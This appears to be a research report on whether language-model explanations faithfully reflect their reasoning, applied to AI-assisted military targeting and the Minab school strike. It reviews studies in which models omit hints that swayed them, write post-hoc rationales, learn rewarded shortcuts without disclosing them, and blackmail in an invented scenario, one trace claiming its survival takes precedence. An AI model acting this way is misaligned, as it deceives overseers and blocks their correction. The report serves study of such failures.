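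Rewarding faithfulness directly has worked better. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words into questions and checked whether the answers changed. They rewarded two small models for mentioning an insertion when it had changed the answer and for leaving it out when it had not. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no relation) rose from near zero to as high as 0.664, and to 0.691 on types of question absent from training.

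Unfaithfulness seems to depend partly on what developers reward. But training on one kind of insertion, such as random words, mostly did not carry over to another, such as phrases hinting at the user's opinion, so a supplier would need some idea of which cues to train against. In a separate experiment, models learned to predict which insertions would sway their answers but still failed to mention them when explaining their decisions.

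### Few corrections after a strike

Unfaithful rationales can do more harm where reviewers seldom learn of their mistakes. The physician in the epilepsy example may see the patient again, and a run of poor predictions could eventually undermine the physician's trust in the model. An officer who approves a strike may learn that the missile hit the building but not that the people inside were civilians. An officer who rejects a target nomination may never find out whether it was sound.

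Even when a strike is investigated, as at Minab, the findings can take a long time to appear. If the military cannot tell whether an attack relied on an algorithm, as after the 2024 strikes on Iraq and Syria, no one may ever trace a known error back to the software. Without outcomes to learn from, reviewers must judge a system largely by what it shows them, and language models are trained in ways that favour text readers approve of.

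### Models that people can read directly

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes replacing opaque models with models that people can read. If an explanation matched a model completely, she argues, people could use the explanation in place of the model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its reader cannot tell where. Even one that predicts the model's outputs well can name the wrong cause. For example, a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record may produce outputs that correlate with race, so the explanation "it relies on race" would fit the outputs but misdescribe the model. Rudin was discussing a second model that explains the first, but a language model's own rationale also simplifies its calculation.

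Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. She compares it with a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. The two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. A judge can see that the three rules leave out factors such as the seriousness of the current charge, and can allow for them. A targeting rule that nominated compounds by surname would be equally visible, and a reviewer could refuse to apply it. Rudin also notes that a mistaken score can lengthen a prisoner's sentence at no cost to the company that sold the tool.

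Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and criticises a chart in DARPA's call for bids that depicts the trade-off without supporting data. Her evidence is strongest for structured data, such as tables of ages and arrests. Targeting also draws on video, intercepted speech and written reports, which a short list of rules cannot easily handle.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe an attempt by the company Guide Labs to build interpretability into a language model. They used software to label more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts that people can recognise. They then trained a model called Steerling-8B to pass its predictions through a layer of concepts, so that the score of each possible next token y is a sum:

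ℓ(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the remainder that the concepts do not account for. A user can read each contribution and adjust a concept to see whether the output changes as predicted. Training also hid many tokens from the model, so deleting a word to test its influence produces the kind of input the model was trained on. This addresses a weakness in Petsiuk and colleagues' tests, where altering an image could create false evidence.

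The guarantee covers only these contributions, not the whole network. Some components of the concept layer have no human label, and a labelled component can encode information its label doesn't mention. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that inherent interpretability is only a claim until tests support it, and the developer of Steerling-8B ran the model's tests itself.

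Madsen and colleagues warn that even perfectly faithful explanations can contradict each other, because many different models can fit the same data equally well. Two models with nearly identical accuracy can have contradictory explanations for the same case, each faithful to its own model. Guide Labs fixes the list of concepts and the method of attribution before training, but separate training runs still produce different internal numbers. A faithful rationale for compound C would therefore explain only why this model nominated it. An equally accurate model might have nominated it on other grounds, and neither explanation would settle whether those grounds justify an attack.

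Critics usually object that models with a concept layer are less capable, and Steerling-8B trails most models of its size. It averaged 51.6 per cent on seven standard tests, against 60.0 for Meta's LLaMA3 8B and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B, another open model. Madsen and colleagues reply that the six comparison models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, and that Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of their average. In smaller experiments across a thousandfold range of computing power, the loss in capability from the concept layer stayed small and did not grow.

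The gap was wider after further training to follow instructions, which an analyst's assistant would need. Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 per cent on six tests, about a quarter below the average of five comparison models. Guide Labs has not trained a model as capable as those that press reports connect with Maven, so it is an extrapolation to say the performance gap would be small at that level.

Under Rudin's proposed rule, no organisation could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The rule would still allow black boxes that performed better. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. In targeting, the stronger rule might bar an opaque model from ranking compounds on a few recorded facts but still allow a language model to summarise the intercepted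 calls.

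## The case for checking evidence and track record instead

A third view accepts black boxes more readily than Rudin's rule does and doubts that the user of a well-tested system needs any account of its reasoning. On this view, the reviewer should ask what the evidence shows about the target and how often the system has been right about similar targets. The model's internal reasoning matters mainly to the engineers who build and repair it.

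On this view, whether compound C is a military objective depends on whether it is a family's home or a weapons store, not on what prompted the software to nominate it or how faithful its rationale is. Commanders have long received tips from informants whose motives they cannot know, and they look for confirmation elsewhere. They could treat a nomination prompted by a surname the same way, by sending a drone to see who comes and goes. Leaving the watch list out of the final justification would then do little harm, because nobody would be relying on that justification. Nor would anyone have to wait for researchers to agree on how to measure faithfulness.

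### Wood on explainable AI in the armed forces

Wood (2024) argues for this view in detail in *Explainable AI in the military domain*. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Defense Department both treat explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI, but Wood thinks its value is easy to exaggerate. He writes mainly about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, so applying his argument to a language model that proposes targets to a human goes beyond his main subject.

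Many autonomous weapons contain no AI to explain. An anti-radiation missile homes in on signals from radar stations, and close-in defence systems identify threats mainly by speed and heading. Crews need to predict when these weapons will work and when they will fail, and training can teach them to do so. Where military systems use AI, it is often simple enough to understand. Wood thinks some opaque systems, such as the AI pilots from a DARPA dogfighting programme, do jobs in which targeting mistakes are unlikely.

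The harder cases are opaque systems in jobs where mistakes are likely. Wood discusses a drone that maps tunnels. Its operators cannot say in advance what it will do because they do not know what it will find, but the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels. People need to be able to predict only how the system will respond to a given situation. Wood expects thorough training and testing to make a responsibly built system generally predictable, though it could still surprise its users.

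He argues that explanations add little during operations. Nobody will read them if no human is supervising the weapon. When there is a supervisor, a short explanation may omit the feature that the system got wrong, and a full one may take too long to read in combat. He borrows an example from Rudin in which one heat map marked the parts of a dog photograph that supported the label "Siberian husky" and another marked the parts that supported "transverse flute". The two maps looked remarkably similar.

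Wood also worries that an explanation can make a system seem safer than it is. An explanation short enough for combat will probably leave out many subtle factors, and only someone who knows the particular system well can tell which explanations are suspect. Commanders may still assume that anyone who reads the explanations critically can supervise the system, or that training on one explainable system prepares a person for another. He fears that explainability will become a "check box" for permissible use, and that forces will deploy systems nobody can competently handle.

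Wood would pair opaque systems with dedicated handlers, as armies do with dogs, instead of relying on explanations. A handler cannot know what a dog is thinking but learns from long experience when it will misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy. A stranger with a written description of all six would struggle to tell them apart, because "faster and more frantic" means little to someone who has never seen Buddy sniff normally. Explanations would still help engineers design systems and trace faults.

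Wood's example of failure is the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed 290 civilians after its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter. He blames poor cooperation among the people and machines involved, including overconfidence in the ship's combat system, and thinks better communication could have prevented the attack. In his view, a more explainable system would not have addressed the cause.

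Two of Wood's conditions look doubtful for current targeting software. The handlers Wood describes know one system intimately, whereas Maven had more than 20,000 users in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Wood also assumes that armed forces will set their systems to miss some real targets to avoid attacking false ones. An order to strike more than 1,000 targets in a day creates pressure to do the opposite.

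### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made a parallel argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain, and have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London thinks this was reasonable because medical knowledge of causes is patchy and a controlled trial can show that a treatment works without showing why.

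Plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed otherwise. Researchers stopped a trial of high-dose vitamin supplements early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took them had more cancer and higher mortality. Experts may likewise find a model's rationale sensible even when its recommendation is bad.

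London wants regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be reliable. He also wants each system compared with standard care and rechecked as conditions change. He discusses a neural network that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. Those with asthma did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The predictions were accurate under existing treatment, but they would mislead a hospital deciding who needed intensive care. The researchers who reported the problem preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and adjust the weight given to asthma.

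The Asser Institute's *Performance or explainability* (2024) reports that Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers see a similar trade-off in weapons. Simpler, more explainable systems tend to be less reliable and so make more errors, though Rudin disputes that this is inevitable. But when an opaque system makes an error, its user might escape blame because the error was unforeseeable.

Writers on medical AI also disagree about the value of explanations. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues point out that in "explainable" medical AI, the black box still makes the decision and the explanation only approximates its outputs. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians more accurate when they work with AI. If that holds for targeting, a force that cared only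 about results would still have a reason to show explanations.

### What an average accuracy leaves out

London's emphasis on specific tasks matters because an overall accuracy figure can hide serious weaknesses. Suppose a supplier tests a system on 1,000 sites and finds that it correctly labels 95 per cent of them as military or civilian. At 950 of the sites, nothing has changed for years. The other 50 are former military buildings that civilians have taken over. The system could be right about 931 of the unchanged sites (98 per cent) and only 19 of the converted ones (38 per cent). The overall figure weights each accuracy by how common that kind of site is:

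0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.38 = 0.95

This system is wrong about most converted buildings. It would still score 95 per cent overall if it got all of them wrong and every other site right.

Separate results for each kind of site would help only if the reviewer knew which kind was under review. If the database still lists a converted building as a barracks, the reviewer will be wrongly reassured by the 98 per cent figure. Measuring accuracy on rare kinds of site also takes many tests. If a system makes no errors on n independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. After 50 correct answers on converted buildings, the error rate could still be about 6 per cent, and lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 correct answers without an error.

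Reviewers also see only what the system nominates. Suppose a district has 2,000 buildings, of which 100 are military, and the system is right about 95 per cent of each kind. It will nominate 95 of the military buildings and, by mistake, 95 of the 1,900 civilian ones. Half of its nominations will be wrong. If a is the accuracy on each kind and p is the proportion of buildings that are military, the proportion of correct nominations is:

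ap / (ap + (1 − a)(1 − p))

In an area where half the buildings are military, 95 per cent of the same system's nominations would be correct. A track record from military bases is therefore weak evidence of how the system will perform in a town.

### The record for language models in targeting

The public figures for Maven mostly measure speed and volume. Tom's Hardware reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in March that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. That figure does not show how many recommendations were right, or how many came from a language model. The Vals test, in which Claude Opus 5.5 often marked the Minab school as a target, measured errors, but a single site is not enough to establish an error rate.

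Armed forces may have better data that they do not publish. *Conflict Contestable Military AI* describes a "double black box effect", in which military secrecy surrounds an already opaque system and prevents outsiders from verifying it. *Through a Glass, Darkly* reports that Israel has released little about how its targeting software in Gaza works.

Even with full access, a tester would need to know what each target really was, and few cases get as much scrutiny as Minab did. Even the Minab report was still unreleased in September, although officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). A wrongly nominated house may never be investigated.

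Unlike aspirin, the systems also keep changing. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that constant changes to generative models make the military's "test now, deploy forever" approach obsolete. The Pentagon's January strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release, and in May it raised the number of companies cleared to supply such models for its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate models has not kept pace. They also cite HalluLens, a benchmark of fabricated answers, on which error rates ranged from about 27 to 85 per cent on short factual questions. Those scores predate today's models, but the wide range is another reason not to apply one accuracy figure to every model. The enemy may also move or disguise its weapons once it learns what the software looks for.

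A force could still build a more useful record by collecting past cases in which investigators later established what a building was, including many converted and disputed sites, and retesting the model on them whenever it changed. That would come close to what London wants for medicine. The collection would leave out most undiscovered errors, so even a good score would have to be interpreted cautiously.

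### When the model also chooses the evidence

The Minab school strike seems to support checking the evidence, but it also suggests that the check may not happen. Satellite imagery had shown walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings at the site years earlier, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. A reviewer could have recognised the playground without understanding Maven. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site, and that Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target-list work that could previously take hours.

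Investigators found that the analyst's note had been missed, and The Decoder reports that it was stored in a tool with no link to the official target database. Some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, but Palantir says it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, though they can check only the records they have access to. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies.

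A language model may create a further problem by choosing which documents the reviewer sees. Suppose compound C is a family home, the assistant has 100 informant reports about it, and each report has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly describing military activity. If the errors are independent, about five reports will describe such activity, and there is an 88 per cent chance that at least three will. The assistant can then cite three real reports that support what it wrote. If only three reports existed, the chance that all three would be wrong in this way would be 1 in 8,000. The same three reports are therefore much weaker evidence when the assistant has picked them from 100.

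To weigh the evidence, the reviewer therefore needs to know how the assistant selected it. That is a question about how the system works, but it is easier to answer than why the model chose compound C. Ordinary software can log every document a search returned, so the reviewer need not rely on the model's description. An analyst can also search the databases without the assistant for evidence against the nomination. The log would show which reports the model received but not which ones influenced it, and a separate search would take some of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

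### Questions that divide the three views

How much weight a reviewer should give to explanations, and how much to evidence and testing, depends on the answers to these questions:

- Does the reasoning that a model writes before its answer help to produce the recommendation, or does it accompany a choice that the prompt had already settled?
- How often do rationales leave out something that changed the answer?
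- Do names, ethnicity, region or patterns of behaviour sway models that never mention them?
- When a rationale cites a report, did the model rely on that report?
- How much of the reasoning trace reaches a reviewer who reads only a summary or the final justification?
- Do explanations help military reviewers reject bad recommendations, or mainly make them more willing to agree?
- What can a reviewer safely infer from an explanation that may be false?
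- Can a model's rationale meet the standards that intelligence agencies set for human analysts?
- Can a commander who relied on an unfaithful rationale still have acted reasonably under the law of war?

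## Does the written reasoning produce the recommendation?

If a reasoning trace helps produce a nomination, an analyst can read it to see part of how the system reached its choice and look for the step that went wrong. If the prompt had already settled the choice, the trace only explains it after the fact. Researchers test this by altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that if a model depends on its written steps, changing a step that matters should change the answer in a predictable way. If the answer hardly ever changes, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached it. The experiments use exam questions, trivia and short factual profiles, so any conclusions about targeting are extrapolated from civilian tasks.

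### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Much of the later work builds on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, nearly all of whom worked at Anthropic, gave a model questions from eight multiple-choice tests, had it write 100 samples of reasoning for each question, and asked for its answer. They then altered the reasoning and asked again.

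One test measured how often the model still gave its original answer when its reasoning was cut off after each sentence in turn. Reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on school science questions, most of which the model could apparently answer from the question alone.

In another test, the researchers planted a mistake in the model's working. One question said that 30 per cent of a population own a television and that 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2 per cent of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the working, the model continued from the false figure and reached 6 per cent, which was not among the options, then chose 4.67 per cent. The sets of questions on which planted mistakes changed the most answers were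 largely the same ones on which cutting the working short had changed the most.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning improves a model's answers in ways a reader can't see. When they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, the model was no more accurate than it was without reasoning, so the extra computing time did not explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy, so the model was probably not storing useful information in its choice of words.

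Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) changed its answer more often after reasoning than one with 175 billion did. Reasoning also had less effect on easier sums. If this pattern holds for targeting, the written reasoning would affect the recommendation least when the choice is easy for the model, for instance because one owner's name matches a watch list. But the tested models date from 2023, before today's reasoning models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

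An unchanged answer does not prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. A model might add up a column of figures internally and then write out the same sum, making the written working accurate but unnecessary. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning left answers unchanged mostly when the model already leaned strongly towards one option, and that unfaithful reasoning was more common when it leaned weakly.

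A changed answer does not prove that the written reasoning is complete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applies a version of the dots test to traces that never mention a cue the experimenters planted. It replaces the whole trace with a single ellipsis and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. The change shows that the trace influenced the answer, but the trace still omits the cue.

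### Answers the model reaches early

Other researchers look inside the model for signs that it has an answer before it writes any reasoning. They often use a probe, a small program that learns to predict something from the model's internal numbers. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) applied probes to the numbers at the last token before the reasoning began. On most tasks, the probes predicted the final answer with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers pushed the numbers in the direction the probe had identified, the answer often flipped. For most combinations of model and test, this happened much more often than with equally large pushes in unrelated directions.

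Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a model's decision whether to call an outside tool, such as a search engine. In some cases a probe could detect the decision before the model wrote its first word of reasoning. Altering the model's internal activations flipped its behaviour in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and test. The reasoning that followed often supported the new decision, which makes it a post-hoc rationale. *MicroLens* (2026) illustrates the same thing in Gemma, a small model. "Canberra" was already the leading candidate answer in the later layers when the model reached the question mark, well before it wrote the intermediate step, "Australia".

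Still, a model can lean towards an answer and then reason its way to another. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated at the end of each step which answer a reasoning model would give. The estimated answer typically shifted for a while and then settled, often within a single step and well before the trace ended. Stopping the trace once the answer had settled shortened it by up to 55 per cent with negligible loss of performance. This suggests that one part of a trace can help form the answer while the rest only follows it. A reader cannot see where the answer settles, and a neat closing argument for compound C might come entirely after that point.

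### Opposite questions with the same answer

The experiments described so far interfere with the model's text or its internal numbers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) changes only the question. It uses 4,834 pairs of comparison questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The correct answer is yes to one question in each pair and no to the other, so a model that answers yes to both contradicts itself.

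One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash said no, saying that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it also said no, claiming that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. It answered no in 99 per cent of 200 runs of the first question and 63 per cent of 200 runs of the second. Either explanation might seem satisfactory on its own, but neither mentions a tendency to answer no.

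Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models, with 10 answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met all of these conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or no, by at least 5 points, across all questions of that type.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

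GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave unfaithful explanations for about 13 per cent of pairs. The rate was 0.37 per cent for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

Those low rates are good news for reasoning models, but the test detects only one kind of unfaithfulness. Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge that swapping the order of a question might change which facts a model recalls and therefore its answer. In about half of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, the facts changed but the argument did not. In another 18 per cent, the model cited the same facts but argued differently, which faulty recall does not explain. Probes also found traces of the model's leaning toward an answer before the reasoning began.

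The test works because the questions have right answers. Arcuschin and colleagues expect unfaithfulness to be harder to detect where several arguments could be valid, which is closer to the situation when ranking compounds. An assistant could favour C because of an intercepted call and E because of drone video without contradicting itself, as long as it did not rank each above the other. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

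### Putting a reason into the trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether a reasoning trace affects the answer and whether the model reports that effect when it later explains its answer. They asked three open reasoning models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that almost always appeared, which for the scientists was Albert Einstein.

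The researchers then inserted a passage into the trace telling the model to leave the item out, and let the model continue as if it had written the passage. Some passages gave an extreme reason, such as hatred of humans, and others gave a plausible one, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had exploited Einstein's name. Afterwards the researchers asked the model why it had left the item out and counted how often its explanation gave the inserted reason.

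| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Extreme reason disclosed | Plausible reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without the inserted passage, all three models listed the item in more than 99 per cent of answers. When the explanations left out the inserted reason, they often gave a different one, such as a wish to cover a range of scientific fields.

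These results support both advocates of explanation and their critics. The inserted text changed the answers, so a trace can affect the answer, and anyone who read it would have found the reason. But someone who asked for an explanation afterwards usually got a different one, because the model wrote it after the list and nothing required it to repeat the trace. In the invented case, a trace might note that the owner of compound C has a name on the watch list, while the final justification cites only the three reports. A reviewer would need to see the trace to question the match.

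The experiment is weaker evidence that a model's ordinary reasoning guides its choices, because the inserted passages contained orders, such as "NO Einstein". A model may follow an order in its trace more readily than an argument.

The disclosure rates could also be too low. In Hao and colleagues' published case studies, a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) told the model that its reasoning was private. If the main experiment used the same prompt, the model may sometimes have stayed silent because it was following that instruction. The researchers also report 30,000 follow-up answers, one for every altered run, which would include runs in which the item stayed on the list and there was no omission to explain.

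*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserted arguments instead of orders into the traces of 12 open reasoning models. Each of its 7,186 problems came with a believable but flawed case for a wrong answer. To pass, a model had to keep its reasoning, explanation and answer consistent, or openly justify any change of position. The inserted argument also had to change the model's reasoning or answer. The models failed in 49.7 per cent of cases, mostly because their own text was inconsistent. Failures were concentrated in mathematics and programming problems. They were less common in legal decisions and reviews of scientific papers, which resemble targeting more closely.

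The second condition is questionable. It seems to fail a model that openly spots the planted flaw and returns to its original answer, which is what a user would want. Han and colleagues also had trouble testing commercial models, because many have safeguards against outsiders editing their traces. An armed force that buys such a model would probably need the developer's help to run this kind of test.

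*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) describes another weakness of inserted text, which is that the model may ignore a handwritten sentence it would never produce itself. In an invented scenario where models resort to blackmail, handwritten sentences that discouraged blackmail barely changed how often it happened. The researchers then had the model regenerate its own text from the same point until it produced a sentence with the meaning they wanted, and this reduced blackmail far more, in some cases to zero. Editing tests like those of Lanham and colleagues may therefore understate how much a trace affects what the model does.

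Regeneration also showed that some reasons in a trace, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. A reader who took the statement about survival as the motive would probably have been misled.

Macar and colleagues also found that a trace can influence an answer without revealing what influenced the trace. They collected traces in which a model had followed a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, without mentioning it. They then gave the same model the opening sentences of each trace, with the hint removed from the prompt. The more of the trace the model received, the more likely it was to give the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider.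 Similarly, a surname could lead an assistant to focus on the suspicious reports about compound C and overlook the innocent ones. Each sentence of the trace might be true and influence the nomination, but none would mention the surname.

### Reasons for rejecting the other candidates

When a model nominates one compound out of six, its rationale may also say why it rejected the others. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested reasons of this kind, and its experiment is the closest match here to choosing among candidate targets. A model read four or six short profiles, mostly of films and people, and picked the one that answered a question. It then named a candidate it had ruled out and said what that candidate's profile lacked. Rastogi added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked the question again.

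In one example, the model had to say which film's director died later. It ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the film's profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change the choice. The 2010 date came from another film's profile and was false for this director, but Rastogi used it only to test whether the missing date had affected the model's choice.

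The results were mixed. In 387 cases with four options and three models, adding the missing fact switched the choice to the rejected rival in 25 cases where adding the irrelevant sentence did not. In 7 cases, the irrelevant sentence caused the switch and the missing fact did not. The difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but the net change was only about 5 per cent of cases. The same comparison gave no significant result with three other models or in a version with six options.

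The strongest effect was unrelated to the stated reason. In tests with six options, the same irrelevant sentence was added either to the profile of the named rival or to that of an option the model had never mentioned. In 36 cases, the model switched to the rival when the rival's profile had the sentence, but did not switch to the unmentioned option when that option's profile had it. The reverse happened in 9 cases. The rival is probably the model's second choice, so almost any change to its profile may be enough to make the model choose it. This effect could explain some of what looks like attention to the missing fact.

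About 32 per cent of the specific rejections were false, because the profile did contain what the model said it lacked. A targeting assistant making the same mistake might rule out compound D because it lacked drone video, when the video report was in the prompt. That explanation could still be faithful if the model had overlooked the report and rejected D for that reason. A reviewer can find the error by reading the prompt, without testing the model, but would miss it by looking only at the nominated compound.

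Rastogi's paper is a single-author preprint covering one set of questions and six small open models from three families. Most of the rejections also appeared only because the prompt asked for them. In a pilot, models named a rival's missing fact in 20.8 per cent of cases unprompted and 72.5 per cent when asked. Software checks caught a rule that had sometimes recorded the rejected option as the model's choice. Left uncorrected, it would have raised the number of significant results from four to six. More fundamentally, asking the model again produces a second decision, and Rastogi concludes that whether the stated reason caused the original choice "is still unknown".

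### What would settle the question

A convincing test for targeting would use the model that analysts have, on invented nominations that resemble their work, with the developer's permission to read and alter the full trace. Researchers would replace individual steps with ones the model could have written itself, as Macar and colleagues did, and compare the results with those of equally large but irrelevant changes in the same place. Suppose the trace gives an intercepted call as the deciding reason for choosing compound C. If replacing that step changes the nomination but replacing a step about the weather does not, the nomination depends at least partly on the reasoning in the trace. If neither replacement changes the nomination, the step about the call probably had no effect on it.

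Rastogi identifies a smaller gap in the work on rejected candidates. No run included an option that already stated the named fact before any edit. Such a run would help separate the effect of the fact from the effect of where it appears, and it would take less than an hour on one graphics processor.

Researchers could also check the model's internal calculation. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify internal concepts that a model uses both when it reasons in writing and when it answers directly, then disable them and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. They found that only disabling the concepts showed whether they drove the answer, and that similarity between the concepts used in written reasoning and in direct answers was not a reliable sign of faithfulness.

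Even positive results would apply only to the reasons in the trace, which might not include the surname that led to compound C.

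## How often models omit what influenced them

Researchers measure how often models omit an influence, such as the surname behind the choice of compound C, by planting one themselves so they know what to look for. The experiments below all use civilian exam questions, maths problems or logic puzzles.

### How a hint test works

A researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say A. The researcher then asks the question again with a hint that points to another option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the researcher attributes the switch to the hint and checks whether the reasoning mentions the professor. This procedure is a hint test, and its usual measure is:

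faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hinted option

Suppose a hint changes the model's answer in 30 runs out of 100, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of those 30. The disclosure rate is 40 per cent. The other 70 runs do not count because the hint had no visible effect on them, so the rate does not measure how easily hints sway the model. For example, a model that follows only two hints in a thousand and mentions neither has a rate of zero.

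Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023, in the experiments on irrelevant cues described earlier.

### Claude and DeepSeek

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with six kinds of hint about the answer. Among the answers that used a hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and R1's 39 per cent.

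Some hints were meant to be more troubling, such as one telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and giving it the answer. Claude mentioned these hints 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent. The models did not omit hints for brevity, since the traces that left them out were substantially longer on average. A long trace may therefore still leave out something that influenced the answer.

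Chen and colleagues also tried to get an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to disclose its influences more often by training it on hard mathematics and coding problems. The disclosure rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

A further experiment rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose the hinted answer in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. When asked which food or condition increases cancer risk, a model might choose the hinted answer, fish, and write a long argument for it. A supplier that rewarded a targeting assistant for matching past nominations could teach it a similar shortcut, such as copying an old database label and then arguing for it from the drone video, though none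 of the experiments here tests that.

### Twelve open models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. The 498 questions came from a broad academic exam and a set of graduate-level science problems. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The experiment took 41,832 runs, 5,976 without hints and 35,856 with them.

The five written hints switched 10,276 answers. A sixth kind, which moved the hinted answer to the first position, switched only 186, and Young left it out of the rates. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning in each switched case acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. It did in 69.7 per cent of cases overall, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depended on the kind of hint:

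| Kind of hint | What the prompt told the model | Switched answers | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
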